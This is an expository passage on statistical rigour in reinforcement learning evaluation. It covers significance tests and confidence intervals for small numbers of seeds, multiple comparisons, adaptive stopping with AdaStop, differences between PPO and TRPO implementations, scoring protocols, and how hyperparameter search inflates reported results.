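A nominal 5% false positive rate is accurate only if the test's assumptions hold, and reinforcement learning scores are often far from normally distributed. *How Many Random Seeds?* measured the real rate by repeatedly drawing two random groups of N runs from 42 runs of DDPG and testing for a difference between them. All the runs came from one algorithm, so every declared difference was a false positive. With groups of five, the rate was around 10% for the bootstrap and slightly above 5% for Welch's test.

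The broader 2019 follow-up compared six tests on simulated scores with normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and on the 192 runs each of SAC and TD3. The bootstrap had a very high false positive rate unless N was above about 40, and Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs.

Textbooks often recommend rank-based tests for data that are not normal. The best known is the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one algorithm's runs tend to rank higher. In the simulations it failed badly when one algorithm had a skewed distribution and the other a symmetric one, and more runs made it worse. The test measures how often a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other. This can differ from half the time even when the two medians are equal, and more runs make the test more likely to detect that difference. With three runs per algorithm,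 the test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, because p is 0.1 even when every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other.

Welch's test was the most robust, though its false positive rate still reached about 10% when at least one distribution was skewed. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend using Welch's test with a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, to keep the actual false positive rate under 5%. The stricter threshold lowers the test's power, so researchers who use it need more runs than the table above suggests.

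### Different intervals from the same ten runs

Papers often show error bars instead of a statistical test, and bars that look alike can mean different things. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with ten runs of DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. It estimates the true mean from 250 runs and checks which intervals around the ten-run average contain that estimate.

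| Range | What it describes | Main assumption | Result with ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± one standard error | Uncertainty about the mean, at only about 66% confidence | Roughly normal scores | Missed the true mean |
| Student's t interval | Uncertainty about the mean | Roughly normal scores | Missed the true mean |
| Bootstrap interval | Uncertainty about the mean | The runs resemble the whole distribution | Missed the true mean |
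| Sample Bernstein interval | Uncertainty about the mean | Scores lie between known limits | Contained the true mean, but was very wide |
| Tolerance interval | Where most individual runs fall | None, in its general form | Needs about 46 runs |

The t interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. For 95% confidence, the multiple is 4.30 with three runs and 2.26 with ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. A band of one standard error around the mean of three runs is therefore less than a quarter as wide as the 95% t interval.

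The t and bootstrap intervals failed because about 5% of DQN's runs on PuddleWorld score very badly, and none of the ten runs did. A set of ten will miss these bad runs about 60% of the time. The runs then look consistent, the average is too high and the interval is too narrow.

The guide suggests that about 20 runs are enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task, and 30 for the mean. That seems optimistic, because by the same arithmetic 20 runs would include no failure 36% of the time, and 30 runs would include none 21% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

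The Bernstein interval allows for rare bad scores that the experiment has not yet produced, but this makes it too wide for most purposes. In the guide's experiments, the Bernstein interval needed up to 1,000 runs to separate DQN from another algorithm, while the bootstrap needed 30.

Like the percentile range that Tanaka and Mahmood propose, a tolerance interval describes individual runs, but it is wider to allow for the limited sample. It needs many runs. Without assumptions about the distribution's shape, the range from the worst to the best of ten runs has only a 26% chance of covering at least 90% of the runs an algorithm could produce.

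### Intervals for a difference

Readers often compare two algorithms by checking whether their error bars overlap. Non-overlapping 95% intervals are good evidence of a difference if they are accurate. Henderson and colleagues published bootstrap intervals from five runs on Hopper that ran from 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO and from 2,589 to 2,847 for PPO. These intervals are seven points apart, but bootstrap intervals from five runs are usually too narrow, so the evidence that TRPO is better is weaker than it seems.

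Two algorithms can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. When two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006. Computing a single interval for the difference is better.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends pairing the runs. The researcher gives both algorithms the same environment seed, subtracts one score from the other within each pair, and computes an interval for the average difference. If a seed produces a difficult starting position, it affects both algorithms, and the effect cancels out in the subtraction. Pairing requires separate random number generators for the agent and the environment. If they share one generator, a larger network draws more random numbers for its initial weights, so the two agents start in different places despite having the same seed.

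Pairing helps only if the paired scores are correlated, and Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation even between paired runs of a single algorithm. Pairing also halves the degrees of freedom. With five pairs the threshold for t rises from 2.31 to 2.78, so pairing uncorrelated runs reduces power.

### Testing many differences at once

A 5% false positive rate applies to one test. Comparing every pair among five algorithms takes ten tests. If all five perform equally well and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Statisticians call this probability the *family-wise error rate*.

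The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests and a threshold of 0.05, each p-value must be below 0.005. This lowers statistical power, and keeping power at 80% takes about 1.7 times as many runs. Holm's method loses less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

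Running fewer tests is often better still. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a researcher who adds a new way of sampling stored experience to both DQN and A3C. The four resulting agents make six pairs, but the only two that matter compare each algorithm with and without the change.

Learning curves raise the same problem, because testing for a difference at every evaluation point means running a hundred tests or more. Colas and colleagues suggest choosing a criterion in advance, such as a significant difference at more than 50 of the last 100 points. On average, 100 tests at the 5% level produce five false positives, so the chance of 50 or more is at most 5/50, or 10%. Lowering the threshold for each test to 2.5% reduces that limit to 5%.

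### The dispute over significance tests

Researchers disagree about whether to use significance tests. Henderson and colleagues argued in 2017 that the lack of such tests made it hard to tell which improvements were meaningful, and Colas and colleagues then worked out which test to use and with how many runs. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues advised against tests with a cutoff such as p < 0.05 and recommended reporting confidence intervals and effect sizes instead.

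One of their objections is that people misread a non-significant result as proof that two algorithms are equally good. In the DDPG example, five runs give p = 0.1, which sounds like a negative result, but the 95% Welch interval for the difference is about −360 to 3,130 points, so the new version could be slightly worse or almost twice as good. With ten runs the interval is about 420 to 2,850. Their other objection is that, with enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant.

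People also misread the p-value as the probability that the finding is wrong. It is calculated on the assumption that there is no difference, so it does not measure how likely that assumption is to be true. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* cites work suggesting the real error rate for a result at p = 0.05 may be as high as 26%.

Low statistical power makes real improvements easier to miss, and it also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 new methods with five runs each, and 20 of the methods really are better than their baselines by one standard deviation. Welch's test will detect about five of those. Among the other 80, which are no better, about two will look significantly better by chance, so more than a quarter of the apparent improvements are false. With 20 runs each, the test detects about 17 of the 20 real improvements, and the false share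 falls to about 10%.

These are good arguments for reporting intervals, but intervals and tests are closely related. A 95% Welch interval excludes zero exactly when Welch's test gives p < 0.05, so it gives the test's result at the 5% level and also shows the size of the difference. Replacing tests with intervals doesn't fix a small sample. Agarwal and colleagues themselves say that bootstrap intervals for a single task are less useful when N is small, and they instead pool runs from many tasks, a method covered in a later section.

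The stronger case for tests is that some decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to claim an improvement in a paper. Choosing a rule in advance prevents researchers from changing the standard of evidence after seeing the results.

### A pre-registered test in 2026

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proposes an algorithm that learns only from judgements about which of two attempts went better, without numerical rewards. For each main claim, Yu wrote down the test, the correction for multiple comparisons and the decision rule before starting the runs, a practice called pre-registration.

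An early experiment with three seeds had suggested that the new algorithm was the least sensitive to hyperparameters. The pre-registered test used ten seeds for each of nine configurations and measured how much of its best performance an algorithm kept at its worst configuration. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the new algorithm kept 89% and PPO kept 54%. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm, PPO kept 92% and the new algorithm kept 74%. The confidence interval for the difference excluded zero on both tasks. Yu dropped the claim. The extra seeds helped to refute it, and so did the second task, because the LunarLander result alone would have supported it.

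The same paper shows that a few runs can miss a rare failure. In a five-seed experiment, the new algorithm scored −86 ± 1 on Acrobot, where ± gives half the width of a 95% interval. In the ten-seed experiment, it scored −128 ± 94 because one run finished below −400.

Yu also tested whether the new algorithm was as good as GRPO, a related method that does receive numerical rewards. Yu found no significant difference between them on any of four tasks, but did not treat this as proof that they were equal. Yu used an *equivalence test*, in which the researcher chooses the largest difference that would not matter, here 10% of GRPO's improvement over a random policy, and has to show that the true difference is smaller. The test showed equivalence only on LunarLander. On the other three tasks, scores varied too much between seeds to show that the algorithms were either equivalent or different.

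### Deciding when to stop

All the methods so far assume that the number of runs is fixed in advance. Many researchers would rather start with five, look at the results and add more if they are unclear. Repeating an ordinary test after each batch inflates the false positive rate, because each test is another chance to get a false positive. For normally distributed scores and a 5% threshold, the rate is about 8% after two tests and 14% after five.

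Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop to make this approach safe. It uses a permutation test, which relies on the fact that if two algorithms have identical score distributions, it makes no difference which scores carry which label. With five runs of each, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the gap between the two algorithms.
2. Shuffle the labels on the ten scores many times and recalculate the gap each time.
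3. Stop and declare a difference if the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.
4. Otherwise, train each algorithm five more times and repeat with all the scores so far, up to a maximum number of batches.

AdaStop keeps the overall false positive rate at 5% by dividing that 5% among its checks, so with six batches each check gets less than 1%. To compare more than two algorithms, it shuffles the scores for every pair and compares the largest real gap with the largest shuffled gap. If the real gap is significantly larger, AdaStop removes that pair and tests the next. This controls the family-wise error rate, usually with less loss of power than the Bonferroni correction.

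Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on the published SAC and TD3 scores, using at most five batches of four runs per algorithm. It detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per algorithm on average, though a single comparison could take all 20. Tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 for a power of 80%. In the team's own experiments on Half-Cheetah, five runs per algorithm were enough to separate SAC from DDPG, TRPO and PPO. On Hopper, SAC and PPO were still indistinguishable at the limit of 30 runs. AdaStop then reports that the two perform equally, which means only that it found no difference.

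Colas and colleagues advised against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs because their version produced too many false positives, but the problem was probably in their code. Their results for two runs per algorithm are what one would expect from code that declares a difference whenever both runs of one algorithm beat both runs of the other, which happens by chance a third of the time. A correct permutation test can never reach the 5% level with two runs per algorithm.

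AdaStop has weaknesses with small samples. Its guarantee covers algorithms whose score distributions are identical, but researchers usually want to compare means. In simulations where two algorithms had equal means but different distributions, it declared a difference up to 9.5% of the time. The rate rose to 20% in an extreme case where one algorithm did much better than usual in a tenth of its runs. Mathieu and colleagues recommend allowing for at least 30 runs per algorithm in total, even though most comparisons will stop sooner. AdaStop also handles only one task at a time.

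## Implementation details and evaluation protocol

Every test in the previous section assumes that all runs of an algorithm use the same program and scoring method, but neither assumption holds across published papers. Two laboratories that both report results for PPO on Half-Cheetah may have used different programs and different versions of the task, and one may have averaged its scores over the last 100 episodes while the other reported its best evaluation of the run.

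### Three programs called TRPO

In 2017, researchers could choose from several public codebases for a TRPO baseline. Henderson and colleagues ran three: the original code by TRPO's inventors, the version in rllab (the library Duan and colleagues used for their control benchmark), and the version in OpenAI Baselines, a collection of reference implementations. They did the same for DDPG, where one codebase was rllab++, an extension of rllab. Each agent's policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for two million steps. The table gives the mean final return of five runs, plus or minus one standard error.

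| Algorithm | Codebase | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| TRPO | rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 4198 ± 606 | 1632 ± 459 |
| DDPG | rllab++ | 2771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG | rllab | 1573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

Chance does not explain the largest gaps between implementations. For TRPO on Half-Cheetah, comparing the original code with OpenAI Baselines gives a Welch's t of about 5.9, which is strong evidence of a real difference even with five runs each. The gap between rllab and OpenAI Baselines on the same task (t = 1.5) could be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the task. OpenAI Baselines has the lowest TRPO score on Half-Cheetah and the highest on Hopper, though its lead over the original code on Hopper is small compared with the variation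 between runs.

Any of these TRPO implementations could have served as the baseline in a paper promoting PPO. In the same experiments, PPO from OpenAI Baselines scored 2201 on Half-Cheetah, more than ten times the score of TRPO from the same library. It scored only 262 points more than the original TRPO code, and that difference was not statistically significant (t = 0.7).

The networks matched, but some other settings differed. rllab's TRPO estimated future returns with a linear function, the only option the library offered, and the codebases trained their value estimates with different optimisers. For the learning curves that compare the three programs, Henderson and colleagues also gave rllab and the original code 20,000 steps of experience per update, against 5,000 for OpenAI Baselines. Over two million steps, Baselines therefore made 400 updates while the other two made 100 each. The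 experiment can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of these choices, and a reader who knew only the algorithm's name and the network size would have known about none of them. Henderson and colleagues recommend that anyone who reimplements a baseline first check that it matches the results of the original code.

### The parts of PPO outside its clipping rule

PPO's best-known idea is its clipping rule. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be an estimate of how much better that action was than the policy's average. PPO maximises the average of

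min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the agent gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one update. This is meant to keep each new policy close to the last, which TRPO does with an explicit limit.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read the PPO code in OpenAI Baselines and found nine changes besides clipping that the PPO paper barely mentions or omits. For example, the code divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, rescales observations, uses a special scheme to set the network's initial random weights, and lowers the learning rate during training. These changes don't depend on clipping, so Engstrom and colleagues could remove them from PPO and add them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each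 score in the table below.

| Agent | Update rule | Extras | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipping | Yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | Clipping | No | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Explicit limit | No | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | Explicit limit | Yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |

On Hopper, full PPO scores 470 points higher than plain TRPO. Changing only the update rule, from TRPO to PPO-M (PPO without its extra implementation details), gains 99 points, while adding those details to TRPO gains 423. On Walker, PPO-M scores slightly lower than TRPO.

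Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the extras matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, and the table supports this on all three tasks. Their further claim that the update rule has no significant effect once the extras are held fixed is too strong. On Humanoid, TRPO+ clearly outperforms PPO, with a 95% confidence interval of 979 to 1083 against 785 to 827, and with 80 agents such intervals are fairly reliable. Part of that advantage may come from tuning, because the team searched for the best set of extras for TRPO+ but gave PPO the standard ones.

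They also removed the clipping from PPO and kept the extras, again after a search for the best set. This agent scored 2867 on Walker, 2371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It beat PPO-M, which has the clipping but not the extras, on every task.

The clipping rule also does not reliably keep ρ within the allowed range. At the start of each update, the new policy equals the old one, so every ρ is 1 and the clip has no effect on the first gradient step. If that step is large, ρ can move well outside the range. For a sample where clipping applies, the gradient is then zero, so it does not move ρ back. In the Humanoid experiments, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit, with or without the extras. The extras changed how the algorithm learned as well as its score. The average distance between successive policies stayed small, but it rose throughout training for PPO-M, while for full PPO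 it peaked halfway and then fell.

### Thirty-seven details

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a post on the ICLR Blog Track, examines which program counts as PPO, since OpenAI revised its code several times after publishing the PPO paper. On Breakout, the paper's version scored 274.8, a rewritten version scored 114.3 in OpenAI's October 2018 benchmark, and the last version, from January 2020, scored about 409 when the post's team ran it. A Breakout score reported for "the official PPO implementation" could have come from any of these versions.

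The post takes the 2020 version as the reference and lists every detail needed to rebuild it: 13 for all tasks, nine for Atari, nine for continuous control, five for networks with memory and one for a special type of action. Some are hard to guess. For example, OpenAI's code sets the optimiser's epsilon, a small constant that prevents division by zero, to 10⁻⁵, while PyTorch defaults to 10⁻⁸. The value is not in the paper, and the code has no option to change it. Another detail is pressing the fire button at the start of any game that waits for it. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind staff could say where that rule came from.

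The team checked the list by writing its own PPO from it and comparing the learning curves with OpenAI's, using three seeds on each of three tasks in most categories. The curves matched closely, which shows that the 37 details are enough to reproduce OpenAI's program. It doesn't show that all of them help, nor does the post claim this.

It is less clear which implementation details help. Engstrom and colleagues found no evidence that clipping the value estimates improves performance. A larger 2021 study of robot tasks by Andrychowicz and colleagues, summarised in the ICLR Blog Track post, found that clipping them can hurt. That study also found that rescaling observations helped a lot, but lowering the learning rate brought only small gains, on four of five tasks. Both studies used simulated robots, so their rankings may not apply to Atari.

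Similar work has since begun on language models. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) examines OpenAI's 2019 code for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. It identifies important details that researchers often overlook and shows how to replicate the original program in newer software.

### PPO in five libraries

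Implementations of the same algorithm can still perform very differently, even with identical hyperparameters. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO from five popular libraries, training each implementation five times on 56 Atari games with the same hyperparameters, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Half of the runs with OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL beat the human tester's score, compared with fewer than 15% of those with RLlib and Tianshou.

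Hundal and colleagues suspect serious bugs in the two weak implementations but did not find them. The ICLR Blog Track post includes results from Tianshou's developers, who report a score of about 400 on Breakout, as good as the other libraries' scores. Tianshou can evidently train a strong agent in some set-up, so its low scores may come from a mismatch between its code and the imposed settings.

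Even the three strong libraries differed significantly on nine games. With 56 games and a 5% threshold, about three such results would appear by chance. Only four of the nine remain significant after a Bonferroni correction: Atlantis, Double Dunk, Chopper Command and Krull.

The team then searched the source code for causes and found three differences between the implementations. Removing two of them did not change the scores. The third was the time limit. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL ended every episode after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, while OpenAI Baselines allowed longer episodes. On Atlantis, OpenAI Baselines averaged about 2.1 million points against roughly 0.9 million for the others. With the same limit, its average fell to 0.85 million. Applying the limit also removed the differences on Double Dunk and Tennis. Six games still differed at the 5% level, but only the difference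 on Chopper Command is beyond reasonable doubt. OpenAI Baselines scores about 900 there and the other two between 5,500 and 6,100, and nobody has explained why.

Hundal and colleagues also repeated three of the DDPG experiments that Islam and colleagues had run on Half-Cheetah, using the DDPG in Stable Baselines3. A larger batch size still worked best, but the largest network no longer beat all the others, and leaving rewards unscaled no longer helped. They describe two of the three conclusions as flipped, though "not confirmed" would be safer because five runs per setting often miss a real difference. Either way, tuning advice from one codebase may not apply to another. In a literature search, they found 23 papers, mostly from two 2023 conferences, that had treated implementations as interchangeable.

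### From a run to a score

Even with the code fixed, researchers have to choose how to reduce thousands of episode returns to one number. A *final average* is the mean return over the last episodes of training, or over a set of test episodes run after training. An *average over training*, which Tanaka and Mahmood used, includes every episode. A *maximum* is the best evaluation at any point in the run. Islam and colleagues trained TRPO five times on two tasks and reported both the average return and the maximum average return.

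| Task | Training iterations | Average return | Maximum average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 500 | 2021 | 3229 |
| Hopper | 5,000 | 2421 | 3476 |
| Half-Cheetah | 500 | 3576 | 3981 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,000 | 5011 | 5197 |

On Hopper at 500 iterations, the maximum return is 60% higher than the average, compared with only 11% higher on Half-Cheetah. Hopper is a one-legged robot that falls over easily, so one bad update can ruin a good policy, and the return swings up and down during training. The maximum reflects the peaks but not the collapses, so reporting it overstates the performance of unstable algorithms most.

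Reporting the maximum return instead of the average can also reverse a comparison. Henderson and colleagues compared Islam's rllab results on Hopper with their own runs of TRPO from OpenAI Baselines, both at 500 iterations. OpenAI Baselines had an average return of 2965, 47% higher than rllab's, but its maximum of 3034 was 6% lower than rllab's.

Papers from the period reported different metrics. For TRPO on Hopper, the rllab benchmark reported an average return of 1183. Another paper that used TRPO as a baseline reported only a maximum, 2486, and the published evaluation of the original code reported a maximum of 3669. The highest figure is about three times the lowest, and a reader could not tell from these figures alone how much of the difference came from the code, the settings or the metric.

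The best-documented case of a misleading maximum score comes from the Atari 100k benchmark. DER is a version of Rainbow adapted to learn from little data, and CURL adds an extra training task in which the network learns to match different crops of the same screen. The CURL paper reported the best of ten evaluations made during training, whereas DER's score usually came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, its results were far above those published for CURL. Their experiments strongly favoured DER when both agents were scored the same way, although CURL had apparently beaten it.

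CURL used 20 runs, more than almost any other paper on that benchmark. The extra runs did not remove the bias from taking the maximum over each run's evaluations, and only made the biased average more precise. The best of ten evaluations overstates an agent's typical score, just as the best of ten seeds does, even if the agent learns nothing between evaluations.

SUNRISE is another algorithm that builds on DER. Its developers tried eight configurations on each game, with three runs each, and kept the best one for that game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this procedure for DER by tuning a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect. The "tuned" DER recovered much of SUNRISE's reported improvement.

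Some researchers defend reporting the maximum across runs by arguing that, in practice, one would train several agents and deploy the best. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the algorithm under study is then "train N agents and keep the best". Its results are also random, so an experimenter must repeat the whole procedure several times, and N training runs provide only one sample of it. Agarwal and colleagues consider the average over the final training episodes a relatively safe choice.

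Smaller choices in testing matter too. The paper on DrQ, another Atari 100k algorithm, tested its agent with 5% random actions, where 0.1% is standard for this type of agent. The DDPG code in OpenAI Baselines interrupted test episodes for training, so several successive policies each played part of the same episode. Henderson and colleagues changed it to test a single policy on ten full episodes.

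A correctly measured return can still mislead. On Swimmer, an agent can reach a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing without really swimming. Henderson and colleagues recommend showing videos of the trained agent along with its score.

### Settings of the environment

An Atari 2600 is deterministic, so the same joystick moves always produce the same game. An agent could in principle score well by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. To counter this, DQN's developers started each episode with a random number of idle moves. In 2018, Machado and colleagues proposed a stronger remedy called *sticky actions*, which randomly repeats the agent's previous action. The Arcade Learning Environment now applies sticky actions by default, according to Castro (2025) in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*.

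Both settings change a game's difficulty, as the Breakout scores from Nagarajan and colleagues and Rainbow's two published medians show. Scores from before and after 2018 may therefore come from different tasks with the same name.

Other defaults differ between libraries. In games with several lives, CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 treat each lost life as the end of an episode, whereas Gymnasium and Dopamine wait until the game is over. Castro trained DQN both ways, with five seeds, and found a large difference in performance. Changing how many frames each action lasts, or how many recent screens the agent sees at once, also had large effects. Researchers who use a library's defaults make these choices without writing them down.

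Time limits affect training as well as scoring. When a time limit stops an episode, the agent could still have earned reward, but an algorithm that treats the cut-off as a true ending assigns no value to what would have followed. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.99. Its current state has a value of 100, but if a time-out counts as an ending, the learning target for the last step is 1. The official PPO code makes this mistake, and the ICLR Blog Track post deliberately copies it to reproduce the original results.

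MuJoCo tasks, such as Half-Cheetah, also change between versions. The PPO paper used v1, and later libraries used v2 or v3. The table shows some PPO results on Half-Cheetah, compiled in the post from the libraries' own documentation and papers.

| Library | Task version | Training steps | Seeds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanRL | v2 | 2 million | 2 | about 1683 |
| ChainerRL | v2 | 2 million | 10 | 2404 |
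| Stable Baselines3 | v3 | 1 million | 1 | 5819 |
| Tianshou | v3 | 3 million | 10 | 7337 |
| RLlib | v2 | 44 million | 1 | 9664 |

The results in the table differ in code, task version, training length and number of seeds, so they cannot show whether Tianshou's PPO is really three times as good as ChainerRL's. A new paper that copies one of these figures as "PPO on Half-Cheetah" will have the same problem with its own comparisons.

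In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is part of the task, so a change of dataset version can make scores incomparable. D4RL's MuJoCo datasets went from v0 to v2 with only the suffix of their names changing. If a paper trains its new method on v2 but copies the baseline's v0 score from an older paper, it compares agents that learned from different data. Rerunning the baseline on v2 avoids this problem, and offline training usually takes little enough compute to make that practical.

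### Separate tasks for development and evaluation

Most researchers now develop an algorithm on the same games they use to report its score. They repeatedly adjust the design and settings based on the results, so the final score partly measures how well they have fitted the algorithm to those games. In most of machine learning, this would count as testing on the training data.

Castro proposes that every paper state which environments it uses for development and which for evaluation. Ideally the two sets share no games, and researchers compare their algorithm with others only on the evaluation set. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their agents on five training games in 2012 and tested them on others, but this practice has since become less common. Castro also asks researchers to state the length of training and the discount factors used in training and in scoring, since these factors usually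 differ.

Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games, with five seeds per game, and their ranking depended heavily on the subset. This supports naming the games in advance, because a researcher who can pick the subset afterwards can often determine which algorithm ranks higher. It is weaker support for separating tuning games from evaluation games, because it doesn't measure how much worse an agent tuned on some games performs on others.

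Stating which games were used for tuning and which for evaluation is easy, but keeping the two sets separate uses up games and computing time, and the separation can never be complete on an old benchmark. Many standard settings for Atari agents, such as clipping rewards and repeating each action for four frames, come from work on these same games, so a new agent that inherits them has already benefited from years of development on its evaluation set.

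## Hyperparameter tuning and unreported search

Researchers can also fit an algorithm to a benchmark by trying many hyperparameter configurations and reporting the one that scores best. Papers usually list that configuration but often omit how many others the team tried. The number matters because a longer search can raise the reported score even if the algorithm is no better.

### How tuning works

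Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted 16 hyperparameters for DQN, 24 for PPO and 25 for Rainbow, leaving out those that set the shape of the network. Tuning them takes four steps:

1. Define a *search space*, which lists the hyperparameters to vary and the values or range allowed for each.
2. Run *trials*. One trial trains the agent with one configuration, on one or more seeds, and records the score.
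3. Apply a *selection rule*, such as the highest average return over the last 100 episodes.
4. Train the chosen configuration again for the final results.

A grid search tries every combination of values, which soon takes too much compute. Seven hyperparameters with three values each make 2,187 combinations, as Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) point out in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. Random search instead tries a fixed number of randomly chosen configurations. More elaborate tools use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, or stop trials that perform poorly. Many researchers still adjust two or three settings by hand.

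In supervised learning, researchers can set aside part of the data and choose the configuration that does best on it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that it isn't obvious how to do this in reinforcement learning. An agent that generates its own experience has no fixed dataset to set aside, so researchers mostly tune on the task they report results on, and sometimes on the same seeds.

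### The best of many trials

Suppose a hyperparameter has no effect, and every configuration gives an average return of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100 between runs. If a team runs ten configurations once each and reports the best, the reported return will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1,154, just as it would be for the best of ten seeds. With 100 configurations, it will be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1,251. If the baseline had one run at its default settings, the new method would then look about 25% better on average, even though the two algorithms are identical.

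The inflation in the best score keeps growing with the number of trials, but more and more slowly. If F(v) is the probability that one trial scores at most v, the probability that all n independent trials do so is F(v)ⁿ, which shrinks as n rises. Using more seeds per trial reduces the inflation. Averaging five seeds instead of one cuts the standard deviation of each trial's score from 100 to about 45, so the best of 100 configurations scores about 112 points too high instead of 251, but this takes five times the compute.

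Some configurations really are better than others, so the winner of a search is partly good and partly lucky. Suppose the configurations' true averages have a standard deviation of 100 around a mean of 1,000, and luck adds noise with the same standard deviation. The trial scores then have a standard deviation of about 141, and the best of 100 should score about 1,355. On average, half of its 355-point lead over the average configuration is luck, because luck accounts for half of the variance between trials. If the team reruns the winner on fresh seeds, it should therefore expect about 1,177. The team has to publish the rerun score even if it is disappointing, because going back to pick another configuration starts the selection again.

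Re-evaluating the chosen configuration on fresh seeds removes the luck from its score, but not the advantage of a longer hyperparameter search. Anyone who uses that configuration should get 1,177. The paper will attribute the full 177-point gain to the algorithm, although the baseline might have improved as much with 100 trials of its own.

SiMPLe, the algorithm introduced with the Atari 100k benchmark in 2019, beat Rainbow on it, but Rainbow's developers had chosen its hyperparameters for runs of 200 million frames. Another team then retuned Rainbow for the benchmark's shorter runs, and the resulting version, DER, beat SiMPLe. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo et al., 2024) recounts these results and describes DER as the same algorithm with more careful tuning.

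### Early evidence on network size and reward scaling

One badly chosen setting can ruin a baseline. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper with a policy network of two hidden layers of 64 units and got the return of 2790 described earlier. With layers of 400 and 300 units, a common size in the literature, the return fell to 61. On Half-Cheetah it fell from 2201 to −1180. The same change raised DDPG's return on Half-Cheetah from 4198 to 5579, so giving both algorithms the larger network for fairness would have produced a misleading comparison.

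The larger network made each PPO update change the policy about 33 times as much, by a standard measure of the distance between policies. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a different learning rate or clipping limit might compensate. Because they varied one hyperparameter at a time, the score of 61 shows only that PPO's default settings don't suit a large network.

They also tested reward scaling for DDPG, in which the programmer multiplies every reward by a constant during training. Papers often used 0.1. On Half-Cheetah, DDPG failed to learn with constants below 0.01. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, changed the effect of the constant, and the results were inconsistent between tasks. Reward scaling changes the size of the numbers the network has to predict, and with them the size of its updates.

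### JumpStart: up to 200 trials per algorithm and dataset

These experiments covered a few settings on a few tasks. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of tuning across 114 offline datasets, half from Atari games and half from simulated robots and mazes. The study trained 162,864 policies, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Of the earlier offline studies it lists with known totals, the largest trained 6,750.

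The study compares ten algorithms. Some, such as behaviour cloning, learn to copy the actions recorded in the dataset. Others learn action values but avoid actions that the dataset doesn't cover. They include IQL (implicit Q-learning), BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) and CQL (conservative Q-learning). Five of the ten ran only on the robot and maze datasets.

Omi and colleagues gave each algorithm up to 200 trials on each dataset, with one training run per trial. They used random search and a method that concentrates later trials in regions of the search space where earlier ones did well. They tested every finished policy on 100 episodes and rescaled its return so that a random policy scores 0 and the source of the dataset scores 1.

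They then compared their tuned policies with the original code of five algorithms, using the settings each algorithm's developers recommended or the closest available. With the original code and settings, BCQ ranked above IQL across 49 datasets. After tuning, IQL ranked above BCQ on the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of all scores) and on the average shortfall from a score of 1.

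That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the tuned versions mostly used code from a different library and many of the recommended settings came from older versions of the datasets. It does show that a reader relying on the original code and published settings would have ranked the two algorithms in the wrong order on these datasets.

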